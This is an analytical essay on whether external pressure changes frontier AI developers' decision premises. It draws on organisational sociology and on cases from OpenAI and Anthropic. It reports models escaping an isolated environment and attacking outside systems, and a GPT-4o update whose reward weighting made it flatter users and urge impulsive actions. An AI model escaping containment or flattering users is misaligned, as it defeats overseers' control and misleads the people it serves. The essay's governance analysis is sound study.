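# Can External Communication Change How an AI Developer Makes Decisions?

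## What counts as changing a developer's decisions

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, that trains and releases advanced general-purpose AI models. Regulators, legislators, customers, researchers and campaigners try to influence these companies with letters, reports, complaints and threats of legal action, and sometimes the company then does something different. Sociologists of organisations disagree about whether outsiders can change how a company decides, or can only provoke it into making a decision whose content it settles by its own criteria. To tell these apart, we need to know what a developer decides, who decides it, and what would have to be different afterwards to count as a change.

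### The recurring decisions

A developer repeatedly decides what to train and when to hold back a training run. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. A developer also decides which models its own staff may use, which to release, what to forbid users to do with them, and how much to publish about these decisions. Many smaller choices underlie them. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list some that shape a model's behaviour: who rates its sample answers, what guidelines the raters follow, how to resolve their disagreements, and which requests the model should refuse.

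Most public evidence about these decisions comes from documents that developers write themselves. A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given levels of capability. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic argument about how much danger the developer's models pose. In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company may redact passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

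A few people make the final decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and any plans for development or release that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI has since promised to revise that framework, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still gives the advisory group and the board committee a role. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The board committee's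 power is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

### Decision premises

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated an organisation as a stream of decisions, each of which picks one option while making clear that there were others. Releasing a model in March is a decision because someone could have held it until June. In most such decisions, staff rely on things the organisation settled earlier, which Luhmann, borrowing from Herbert Simon, called decision premises. His *Organization and Decision* has a chapter on premises in general and further ones on programmes and personnel. He also made the much stronger claim, which he called operational closure, that only an organisation's own decisions produce its decisions. The concept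 of premises is useful whether or not that claim is true. Grothe-Hammer (2022), in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, sets out the three broad categories of premises that Luhmann distinguished.

Programmes are rules and goals. OpenAI's framework contains if-then rules. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, the company does not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

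Channels of authority determine who must consult whom and who can give orders to whom. Under Anthropic's policy, who must approve a decision to go ahead depends on the kind of argument in the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board hears about it afterwards. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve.

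The last category is personnel, the choice of who holds a post. Two people with different ideas about acceptable risk could apply the same framework and reach different answers. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would set risk thresholds and help determine when a model needed more safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for the post, then folded the preparedness team into other groups five months later, according to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting. An outsider who had counted the appointment as a lasting gain would have had to revise that view by August 2026.

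People have to interpret a premise each time they apply it, and they sometimes ignore it. Grothe-Hammer gives the example of a rule that staff must clean the shower after every use. Someone has to decide what "clean" and "use" mean, and if nobody follows the rule, it has stopped being a premise for the moment. The text of a rule is therefore weak evidence of change, and later decisions that went differently because of the rule are much better evidence.

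Some premises were also never decided, which is another complication. Luhmann counted an organisation's culture among these, including its unspoken norms, vague values and collegiality. Leaders can influence such things but cannot enact them. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general complained of an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A board resolution could not straightforwardly change that culture.

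### Three depths of change

The shallowest change is a new public statement. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models do not yet fully reflect it. A change to a single decision goes deeper, such as when the company postpones a release, withdraws a feature or lifts a ban. A change to a premise behind the company's decisions goes deeper still, because it governs decisions that nobody at the company has faced yet.

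Suppose an association of children's hospitals writes to a developer because its chatbot gives confident and sometimes wrong drug doses for infants. If the developer publishes a post about its commitment to child safety, it has made a statement, but the chatbot's answers stay the same. If it also blocks infant dosing questions in the current model, it has altered a decision. This helps parents immediately but gives the team building the next model no reason to do anything differently. If the developer adopts a rule against releasing any model that gets more than 1% of infant doses wrong, it has altered a programme. Giving a clinical safety lead the power to stop a release alters a channel of authority, and appointing a hospital pharmacist to that job alters a personnel choice.

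The premise is first tested eight months later, with the next model. If that model gets three doses in a hundred wrong two days before launch and the pharmacist stops the launch, the premise works. If an executive instead grants an exception, and then another for the model after that, the developer has a formal policy that satisfies the hospitals but leaves daily practice unchanged, which organisation theorists call decoupling. The next model might also pass easily, in which case the rule is real but has not yet altered any release, and nobody outside can tell it from a rule the developer wouldn't enforce.

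A developer's public statements can also become premises for its later decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. In its November post, it listed safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) among processes it had introduced. The convincing evidence of a changed decision would be a training run that OpenAI delayed because the documentation fell short.

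Outsiders also differ in how fundamental a change they seek. Most complaints concern one product, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades and recommendations from a campaigning non-profit, addressed the premises behind OpenAI's decisions. It urged the company to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins. Changes like these are harder for a developer to make than withdrawing a feature, and harder to reverse quietly.

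### Telling whether outsiders caused a change

How deep a change goes and who caused it are separate questions, and evidence on one is often poor evidence on the other. Timing is a natural place to start looking for the cause. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated environment and broken into outside systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the model-sharing platform they attacked. On 7 August the company told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra, and would slow its development as the Preparedness Framework required. On 18 August it announced the training pause. The August statement suggests that different events prompted different steps, whereas the first and last dates alone would suggest that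 OpenAI gave way after four weeks of public alarm. OpenAI halted some work in its research clusters immediately after the break-in, so the finding about Astra cannot explain that step. After making that finding, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which the break-in alone does not explain.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as something the company had always said it would do. Companies have an obvious motive to describe a concession as a plan, but the rule about Critical models had been in the framework since April 2025. An existing plan is therefore a serious alternative explanation to outside pressure, and so is the break-in itself, which OpenAI's engineers could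 learn from without reading any criticism. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. General alarm about AI was evidently not enough to make every developer stop, but this comparison helps only a little because OpenAI's models had caused this particular alarm.

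Comparing documents before and after is slower but often reveals more. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of every version of its policy. In April 2026 it issued version 3.1 after readers pointed out two unclear passages, and noted that neither correction significantly changed the substance. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Of these two updates, the log records an outside cause only for the first, but the second made the deeper change because it gave the Trust new authority.

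Even a close match between a demand and a developer's later text is little evidence that the demand caused the change. In July, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to assess internal use before it begins. In November, OpenAI described a safety review that does so, but it tied its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident. Developers can also influence the laws they later follow. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer that complies with such a law may therefore be continuing what it already did. When OpenAI (2026) published a new governance document in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, it called its existing framework "the foundation".

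Some changes have too many possible causes to attribute to any one of them. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would assess its safety work from inside the company. Altman had promised something similar in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out and after Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). California's lawsuit came in the same week as the November announcement, too late to have prompted the September promise. OpenAI also said that the assessments "support" commitments it had made to the White House. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but OpenAI did not say that. Competition, embarrassment and politics all remain possible causes, probably in some combination.

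A tally of visible reversals therefore overstates what outsiders achieve. Suppose they make forty demands of a developer in a year. It ignores or refuses thirty-six and reverses course on four, one of which it had already planned. Journalists report only the four, because a demand that is ignored or refused isn't news. Someone who counted the news stories would conclude that pressure worked every time, when it worked three times in forty. And if each of those three reversals changed only a single decision, none of them changed the premises behind the developer's decisions. In one respect the tally understates outsiders' influence, because it leaves out whatever a company does early to avoid a demand it expects.

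### How outside input enters companies

The broadest evidence on ordinary cases comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies of people who build AI in companies. Most of the studies rely on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and most predate the spread of generative AI or don't cover it. The review names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as developers that future research should examine. Its findings are a guide to how technology companies generally behave, but frontier developers may differ.

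In those companies, outside input mostly comes late and second-hand. Since 2023 more teams have involved users in testing, but usually through intermediaries such as user researchers, and only after the core features are final, so users help find faults but have no part in the design. Outside specialists are expensive and rarely available when a release schedule needs them. The contract workers who label training data often lack the training to spot fairness or safety problems, and they have few channels for reporting the ones they do spot, so those problems rarely reach anyone who makes decisions. Deng and colleagues also warn of symbolic compliance, their term for new committees and paperwork that leave products unchanged. Studies in finance, hiring and healthcare, for example, found companies that formally required fairness testing but gave nobody the time or training to do it.

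Outside pressure also influences developers through their employees. Staff who want more money or time for safety and fairness work cite regulation, customer demand and the company's reputation when they make their case to superiors. Work on making models explainable gained support in some firms once customers visibly asked for it. Regulation is especially effective in companies that already have a strong legal department, and even the prospect of a law can have an effect. It led some companies to write internal policies and create new positions. By the definitions above, these are changes to premises. A count of reversals would miss them, and the regulators who prompted them may never have written to the company.

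## The argument that organisations hear only their own categories

If the prospect of a law can lead companies to create new posts, outsiders have some effect on decision premises. Luhmann did not dispute this, but he argued that outsiders could not determine what the effect would be. He made this argument about companies and other organisations in *Organization and Decision*, and about society at large in *Ecological Communication* (1986). The second book grew out of a lecture he gave after an academy of science asked him in 1985 whether modern society could adjust to ecological dangers. He answered that it could not, as Bergthaller (2018) recounts in *Beyond Ecological Crisis*.

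### How a message becomes information

Luhmann rejected the intuitive picture of communication as a sender handing information to a receiver. According to *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his theory by Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), he divided every communication into three selections. Information is the content, which the speaker selects from everything they might have said. Utterance is the act of saying it, in a particular way and for some reason. Understanding happens when a receiver distinguishes the information from the utterance, and until then no communication has taken place. A rumbling stomach may reveal that someone is hungry, but it isn't communication, because nobody treats the sound as something the person chose to say.

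Understanding in this sense need not be correct. A receiver who misreads the content or the speaker's motive has still understood that somebody was telling them something. They can understand this without accepting what the speaker wants.

Suppose a tenants' association writes to an AI developer because its chatbot gives renters wrong deadlines for contesting an eviction. The association wants the errors fixed, and it wants a say in how the company tests legal answers. A lawyer at the company reads the letter as notice of a possible claim, a researcher as a report of an accuracy problem, and a press officer as a possible news story. Grothe-Hammer makes the same point with a film director who announces a plan to shoot on a yacht in St Tropez with Taylor Swift. The production manager replies that it's too expensive, the assistant director thinks of the viewers, the director of photography thinks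 of the pictures, and the lawyer sees legal problems, so one utterance leads to four communications. In the tenants' case, nobody's job is to consider the request for a say in testing, so that request may lead to nothing. Translation is a useful name for this process, in which an organisation restates an outside demand in terms it already uses to make decisions.

Luhmann's own example was the economy. In *Ecological Communication* he gave each large domain of modern society a code with two values. Law sorts the legal from the illegal, science sorts the true from the untrue, and the economy sorts payment from non-payment. A dying river is neither, so it has no economic meaning until a fishing company loses revenue, a court imposes a fine, or the state puts a price on permits to discharge waste. That price is a single number, which doesn't record why anyone cared about the river. Thirty years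 later, Bergthaller thinks Luhmann predicted events remarkably well. Ecological costs did turn into prices, consumers paid extra for green products, legislatures passed environmental laws, and parties wrote ecological platforms. Bergthaller thinks these changes brought significant benefits but fell far short of the transformation environmentalists had hoped for.

Unlike the economy, however, an AI developer can treat a complaint as a legal risk or a research finding as well as a cost, because it employs lawyers and scientists as well as accountants. Grothe-Hammer calls organisations "multi-referential" for this reason. *Niklas Luhmann's Communicative Systems Theory Framework*, a dissertation chapter on *Ecological Communication*, notes that the book leaves organisations aside. The river example therefore doesn't show that companies respond only to money, and the argument about companies needs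 its own premises.

### The argument in steps

Reconstructed from the two books, it runs as follows.

1. An organisation consists of decisions, each of which builds on its own earlier decisions.
2. A message from outside has an effect only if one of those decisions takes it up.
3. The organisation's existing premises settle whether a decision takes the message up, and as what.
4. Outsiders can therefore irritate an organisation, but they cannot determine what it decides.

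The first premise expresses operational closure, an idea Luhmann took from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In the 1970s they described living things as systems that make their own components. A cell depends on its surroundings for warmth and nutrients, but it makes its own proteins. Similarly, a company depends on others for money, staff and electricity, but only the company can make its decisions.

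Irritation is Luhmann's word for an outside event that disturbs an organisation without determining how it responds. Bergthaller compares it to a singer shattering a wine glass, which requires a note at the frequency at which the glass itself vibrates and would not work on a brick. Baraldi and colleagues add that an event irritates a system only if it differs from what the system expected, and that a piece of news has no informative value the second time. A developer that receives five hundred copies of a form letter learns little from the last four hundred, unless the number of people who wrote surprises it.

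Luhmann used the term structural coupling for arrangements that make disturbances recur. Taxes couple politics to the economy, and contracts couple the economy to law. Grothe-Hammer shows that organisations also build couplings into their own decision premises. For example, a hospital may have a rule that it performs certain treatments only after payment, and a forensic pathologist's position combines medicine with law. An angry post about a chatbot disturbs its developer once, while a contract that lets a large customer audit the chatbot every quarter does so four times a year, and somebody at the company has to prepare for each audit.

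### How well the premises hold

The first premise is hard to refute, partly because Luhmann defined decisions so broadly. *Organization and Decision*, as Grothe-Hammer quotes it, says that practically all behaviour in an organisation, even arriving late for work, can count as a decision once somebody makes an issue of it. By that definition, ignoring the tenants' letter counts too. This answers the objection that companies often drift without deciding anything, but it makes the premise much less informative. The argument needs only the more modest premise that most of what a developer does depends on things it settled earlier, and that premise is true.

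The second premise is false if it covers every kind of effect. If half of a developer's users leave after reading a newspaper investigation, its revenue falls whether or not anyone at the company has seen the article. Luhmann could accept this, because on Bergthaller's account a system's surroundings can destroy it even though they cannot directly determine how it develops. After the users leave, the company still has to decide whether to improve the model, advertise more or dismiss staff. So the premise should be limited to effects on a company's decisions, which makes it plausible.

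Even then, a message can change a company's position before anyone decides how to answer it. Luhmann wrote that once people read that tobacco or butter is bad for them, they are people who should know this, whether they believe it or not. A developer that has opened the tenants' letter can no longer claim ignorance. If a renter later loses a home because of a wrong deadline, a court may ask what the company did about the warning.

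The argument depends mostly on its third premise, where "settle" could mean either that existing premises narrow the response or that they fix it completely. Some evidence supports the first, weaker reading. Besio and Pronzini (2011), in *Inside Organizations and Out*, describe a project by the sociologist Rudolf Stichweh and colleagues on how knowledge spreads internationally. The universities in the study wanted their members to exchange knowledge freely with outsiders, while the firms forbade their scientists to do so and moved knowledge across borders through their own research units. The project relied mainly on interviews, which cannot separate the influence of internal rules from that of commercial competition, but the two kinds of organisation did treat similar knowledge according to different rules.

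The stronger reading conflicts with Luhmann's own account of premises. If staff must interpret a rule each time they apply it, the rule alone cannot determine the answer, and the content of an outside message may influence it.

The conclusion has the same problem. In one sense nobody outside a company determines its decisions, because staff have to interpret whatever they receive, but the same is true of orders from the company's own board. In a more useful sense, an outsider determines a decision by bringing about a result that they intended and could foresee. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and there is good evidence that it sometimes does.

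### Four objections

Some of this evidence comes from Mayntz and Scharpf, two German social scientists who argued with Luhmann for decades. In their lecture *Politische Steuerung* (2005), they recall that he compared economic policy to a rain dance, and they reply that they have seen government policy work. Some of the government programmes they had studied achieved their aims, though others failed. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices while others did not. Mayntz and Scharpf argue that businesses and other bodies react sensitively, and often predictably, when governments change the law or give and withdraw money.

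Courts and funders can also compel companies to act. Luhmann partly conceded this in *Ecological Communication*, where he wrote that the economy is sometimes "forced to react to legal precepts" when it would do better, by its own standards, to act otherwise. A systems theorist can reply that even a court order works only through the company's decisions, since the company may comply fully or grudgingly, appeal, pay the fine, or leave the country. This reply is convincing when an order is vague, such as one to adopt "adequate safeguards", but much weaker when a judge orders a company to delete a named dataset by Friday and can easily check that it has. If every alternative to compliance would ruin the company, it makes little practical difference whether we call the order a determination or an irritation.

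Another objection is that employees bring outside loyalties to work. A safety researcher may read the company's critics, respect them and socialise with them. Luhmann counted only communications as part of an organisation and placed people, as thinking beings, outside it. But he also treated personnel as one of the premises on which an organisation bases its decisions. Baraldi and colleagues note that someone's contacts, abilities and reputation shape their decisions beyond what the role prescribes. A developer that hires a critic therefore changes one of the premises of its own decisions.

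Mayntz and Scharpf describe a case that is harder for Luhmann's theory to explain. In the 1970s and 1980s, many economists turned from managing demand towards freer markets, and governments followed. The business press spread the new ideas, and Oxford economists held a seminar for James Callaghan's Labour cabinet in Britain. Mayntz and Scharpf think the movement of people between senior and staff posts in finance ministries, economics ministries and central banks probably mattered even more. They conclude that the economists influenced politics by explicit communication and did not merely irritate it. Luhmann's defenders could answer that the ministries chose whom to appoint, but the content of the new policies still came from outside, which closure was supposed to make difficult.

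Outsiders sometimes write the premises on which an organisation bases its decisions. A legislature may set a deadline for reporting accidents, or an investor may attach conditions to a loan. Systems theorists are right that such a text becomes a premise only when people in the organisation use it, but this does not settle who determines the resulting decision. If an engineer looks up the statutory deadline and files the report because of it, the legislature has determined that decision in every ordinary sense. Firms can regain some of this control, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman showed in her work on how companies shape what a law comes to mean.

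A final worry is that the theory fits any outcome. A defender of the theory can say that the developer processed an irritation by its own criteria if it does what the tenants ask, and that their letter found no resonance if it ignores them. Mayntz and Scharpf write that Luhmann chose to treat cases of successful steering as chance variation of no theoretical interest, rather than study the conditions under which steering works.

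Besio and Pronzini accept part of this. They write that a system's reproduction of itself "eludes empirical testing", and that systems theorists explore their material for meaningful tendencies more than they test hypotheses on representative samples. They deny that this makes every description acceptable, because scientific methods exclude some and findings can lead researchers to modify the theory. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not show what observation would count against closure itself. Narrower claims can be tested, such as the claim that developers usually restate demands in terms they already used and drop whatever does not fit.

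### What the conclusion leaves open

Grothe-Hammer stresses that Luhmann considered social systems closed and open at once: they connect only their own operations to one another, but those operations can concern anything outside. *Niklas Luhmann's Communicative Systems Theory Framework* explains how this works by separating codes from programmes. The legal code has only two values, legal and illegal, with no third value for "environment". But a new statute can give a river legal significance by changing which discharges into it are illegal. Similarly, a new test may change which models a developer holds back, even if the choice is still between releasing a model and holding it back.

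Even if the argument is right, outsiders can have large effects. Luhmann pointed out that an economically trivial payment can become a political scandal if a politician receives it. A minor complaint may likewise set off a large response, including one that nobody wanted. Translation may also strengthen a demand. The lawyers who treat the tenants' letter as a potential claim may press for a fix faster than the tenants expected.

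The argument gives critics no reason to stop, either. Bergthaller emphasises that Luhmann's theory does not prescribe what activists should do. Its practical lesson, if it has one, is that critics should learn the terms in which a company makes decisions. But critics who adopt those terms may leave out whatever the terms cannot express. For example, the tenants might describe their complaint as an error rate and see the company halve that rate, but still have no say in testing.

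### Teubner's answer for lawmakers

The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner asked how law should work if other parts of society respond to it by their own logic. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, he proposed what he called reflexive law, in which the law restrains itself. It sets up, corrects and redefines democratic ways for those involved in a social process to regulate themselves, but does not take responsibility for the outcome.

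In the tenants' case, a conventional law might prohibit a chatbot from getting more than 1% of eviction deadlines wrong. A reflexive law might require the developer to test legal answers before each release, consult tenants' groups on the tests, publish the results and have a named officer reply to objections. The legislature would leave the acceptable error rate open but change who has to discuss it and what evidence they have to use. In Luhmann's terms, it would be changing the developer's programmes and channels of authority.

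The case for this restraint rests on the regulatory trilemma, an account of how regulation fails. Krimpedia's encyclopedia entry *Trilema regulatório* traces it to Teubner's *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984) and, following the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, sets out three kinds of failure. Law may be ineffective because its logic does not match that of the activity it regulates. It may damage the activity by replacing flexible, local practices with bureaucracy and money. Or political and economic considerations may take over legal reasoning and damage the law itself.

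The 1% rule could fail in each of these ways. Engineers might tune the model to the official test questions without fixing its other mistakes. Researchers might stop looking for unexpected errors and document expected ones instead. Or companies might press the regulator into adopting whichever legal test they find cheapest.

Reflexive law is vulnerable too, because a developer can hold consultations and publish results without changing any release, and reflexive law by design cannot require a particular result. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, a paper for a 1983 conference, Blankenburg also objected that Teubner had placed a proposal about what law should become inside a theory of how law evolves. Teubner replied in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* that his concepts were strategic models that law could use to change itself, not theories about law. If so, legal history gives reflexive law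 no special support, and the case for it depends on its results.

The later reputation of reflexive law is a warning that asking companies to reflect can easily turn into leaving them alone. Its early supporters wanted legal intervention that was more responsive and could learn. Later legal thinkers also relied on society's own norms, but used them to argue for limiting legal regulation. *Law after the welfare state* describes this as an "ironic turn".

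### Two rival accounts of organisations

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a different explanation of the gap between what outsiders demand and what they get. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt the policies, departments and job titles that society considers rational and proper, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. These structures may not help the work and may even hinder it. Organisations cope by decoupling their formal structure from daily practice and avoiding inspections that would expose the difference.

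Luhmann's theory and Meyer and Rowan's differ over whose language the developer uses, though they can seem to describe the same thing. In Luhmann's, the developer restates the tenants' demand in its own terms, and may then change its product sincerely and at some expense. In Meyer and Rowan's, it readily adopts the tenants' terms, perhaps in a "renter protection policy" with an advisory panel, but keeps the policy away from its engineers.

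Decoupling is easier to sustain when outsiders cannot see the work. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an eviction deadline and check the answer, but few outsiders can check how a developer decided to start a training run. We should therefore expect more decoupling in internal decisions than in product behaviour. A company that opens an office for show still has to employ someone to run it, and if that person takes the job seriously, the decoupling can break down.

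In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that managers making ordinary business decisions look for policies that are good enough rather than the best possible. They set targets for things like sales, profit and market share, and keep to their routines as long as results meet them. When a result falls short, they look for a solution near the symptom and near what the firm already does, and search more widely only if that fails. They also tend to deal with conflicting goals one at a time, so a firm can pursue safety one month and growth the next without working out how to trade them off.

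The targets move as well. Cyert and March made each new target a weighted average of the previous target, the firm's recent performance and the performance of comparable firms:

T(new) = a × T(old) + b × P(own) + c × P(others), where a + b + c = 1.

Suppose a developer wanted 60% of its users to return each week, but only 50% did, while its competitors managed 55%. If its next target gives a weight of 0.5 to the old target, 0.3 to its own result and 0.2 to its competitors' result, that target is 30 + 15 + 11, or 56%. The shortfall has shrunk from ten points to six although the product hasn't improved, so a company can stop treating a result as a problem partly because it has become used to it.

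Much of this is compatible with Luhmann, since a target is a decision premise. But Cyert and March also explain when to expect outside complaints to matter, which his theory does not. Complaints matter when they cause a measure that managers already watch to fall below its target, or when they lead managers to adopt a new measure.

### Two arguments from the AI debate

Writers on AI safety have reached related conclusions while drawing little on sociology. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a forum post, starts from the claim that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. The post describes a company that must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit, or lose 20% of its market share for certain. If we treat market share as a measure of the company's value, the expected losses are 10% and 20%, so a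 company that followed only its financial interests would accept the risk of destroying the world.

An AI company's employees might all object to what it is doing and still fail to stop it. The company may hire people who sincerely underestimate the danger. A dissenter may expect resigning to achieve nothing unless others resign too, because the company would hire someone more compliant. Or recognising the danger may require three facts, each known to a different team. The post's author offers these mechanisms, none of which requires a plot, as possibilities and does not claim to know how much each matters in real AI companies.

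A commenter who wrote as an OpenAI employee thought selective hiring was very real, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave under stress. The commenter doubted that secrecy between teams explained much, and knew of only one colleague who had arguably lost a job for acting on such worries, in complicated circumstances. The commenter also wrote that safety research gets a large boost if its advocates can argue that it will improve the product or prevent an embarrassing failure. This is one person's impression, but it weakens the objection from outside loyalties, because employees who share the critics' concerns may have to translate them into the company's terms to get resources.

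Others argue that outsiders should treat AI developers as ordinary profit-seekers. Only investors and large technology companies can pay to train the most advanced models, and they expect a return. A developer that held back for altruistic reasons would risk losing its money and computing power to a rival. On this view, charters and safety frameworks last only until they become expensive, and a developer's policy staff are lobbyists, so critics should concentrate on legislators. They make an exception for technical safety research, because safer products often sell better.

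Profit is a real source of pressure, but the pursuit of it often doesn't determine what a company decides. Two chief executives who both want to maximise profit will choose differently if one expects ruinous lawsuits and the other expects lenient courts. Like Luhmann's view, this one can also be stretched to fit almost any decision. When OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, a supporter could say that it was protecting future revenue. To test the claim, supporters would have to say beforehand which costly decisions a profit-seeking company would refuse to make.

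### What each account predicts

The tenants' letter shows where the accounts differ.

| Account | What the developer does about the letter | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Luhmann | Restates it as a legal risk, an error rate or a press problem, and drops the request for a say in testing | It adopts the request in the tenants' own terms, although nothing in its earlier criteria resembled it |
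| Meyer and Rowan | Announces a policy or panel in the tenants' language and leaves testing as it was | It changes its testing at real cost and tells nobody |
| Cyert and March | Does little until a measure it watches misses its target, then tries the nearest fix | It overhaul its testing while every measure is on target |
| Responsible staff, irresponsible company | Employees sympathise, but get resources only for work that also helps the product | Staff win an expensive change that does nothing for the product |
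| Ordinary profit-seeker | Acts if it expects the complaint to cost more than the remedy | It gives up revenue without expecting a larger loss otherwise |

If the developer corrects the deadlines within a week, almost every account can explain it, so its behaviour over the following year is better evidence for choosing between the accounts. If user numbers have recovered by then and newspapers have stopped covering the story, Cyert and March would expect managers to be working on some other shortfall, and a profit-seeker would keep the tests only if they still paid for themselves. Under Luhmann's theory, the tests could also continue because a rule that began as a response to the tenants may have become one of the developer's own premises, which its engineers apply to the next model without remembering who asked for it.

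## Fast reversals after public complaint: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its ChatGPT assistant, four days after starting to release it. In June 2026 Anthropic changed a restriction on its new model, Claude Fable 5, the day after launch. Both companies acted after public complaints. The rules each company adopted afterwards, and its next similar decisions, indicate how much its decision-making changed.

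### How the flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, occasionally adjusting its personality. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

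OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post did not mention that some of OpenAI's testers had had doubts. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, called the post "relatively thin" and was delighted by the much fuller account that OpenAI published on 2 May.

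In that second account, OpenAI said that it combined several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and that the April update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer wins 7.2 to 5.8. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6. This change in weights makes the training reward flattery, even though nobody decided that it should.

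Before the launch, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of questions. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results with those of the old one. The evidence against launching came from expert testers, employees who spend time with each new model. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

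OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not part of the launch process either. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

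The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both training and the tests, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, but OpenAI had no rule that gave those impressions enough weight to stop a launch.

### What OpenAI changed in its launch rules

The second account promised such a rule. OpenAI undertook to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) as possible reasons to block one. It committed itself to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

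- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

This was a change to a programme, in the terms set out earlier, so it went deeper than the rollback. If the rule had been in force in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped the update. But OpenAI did not specify who would decide, or how serious a tester's doubts had to be. An executive who wants to launch can still decide that the doubts are too vague to count.

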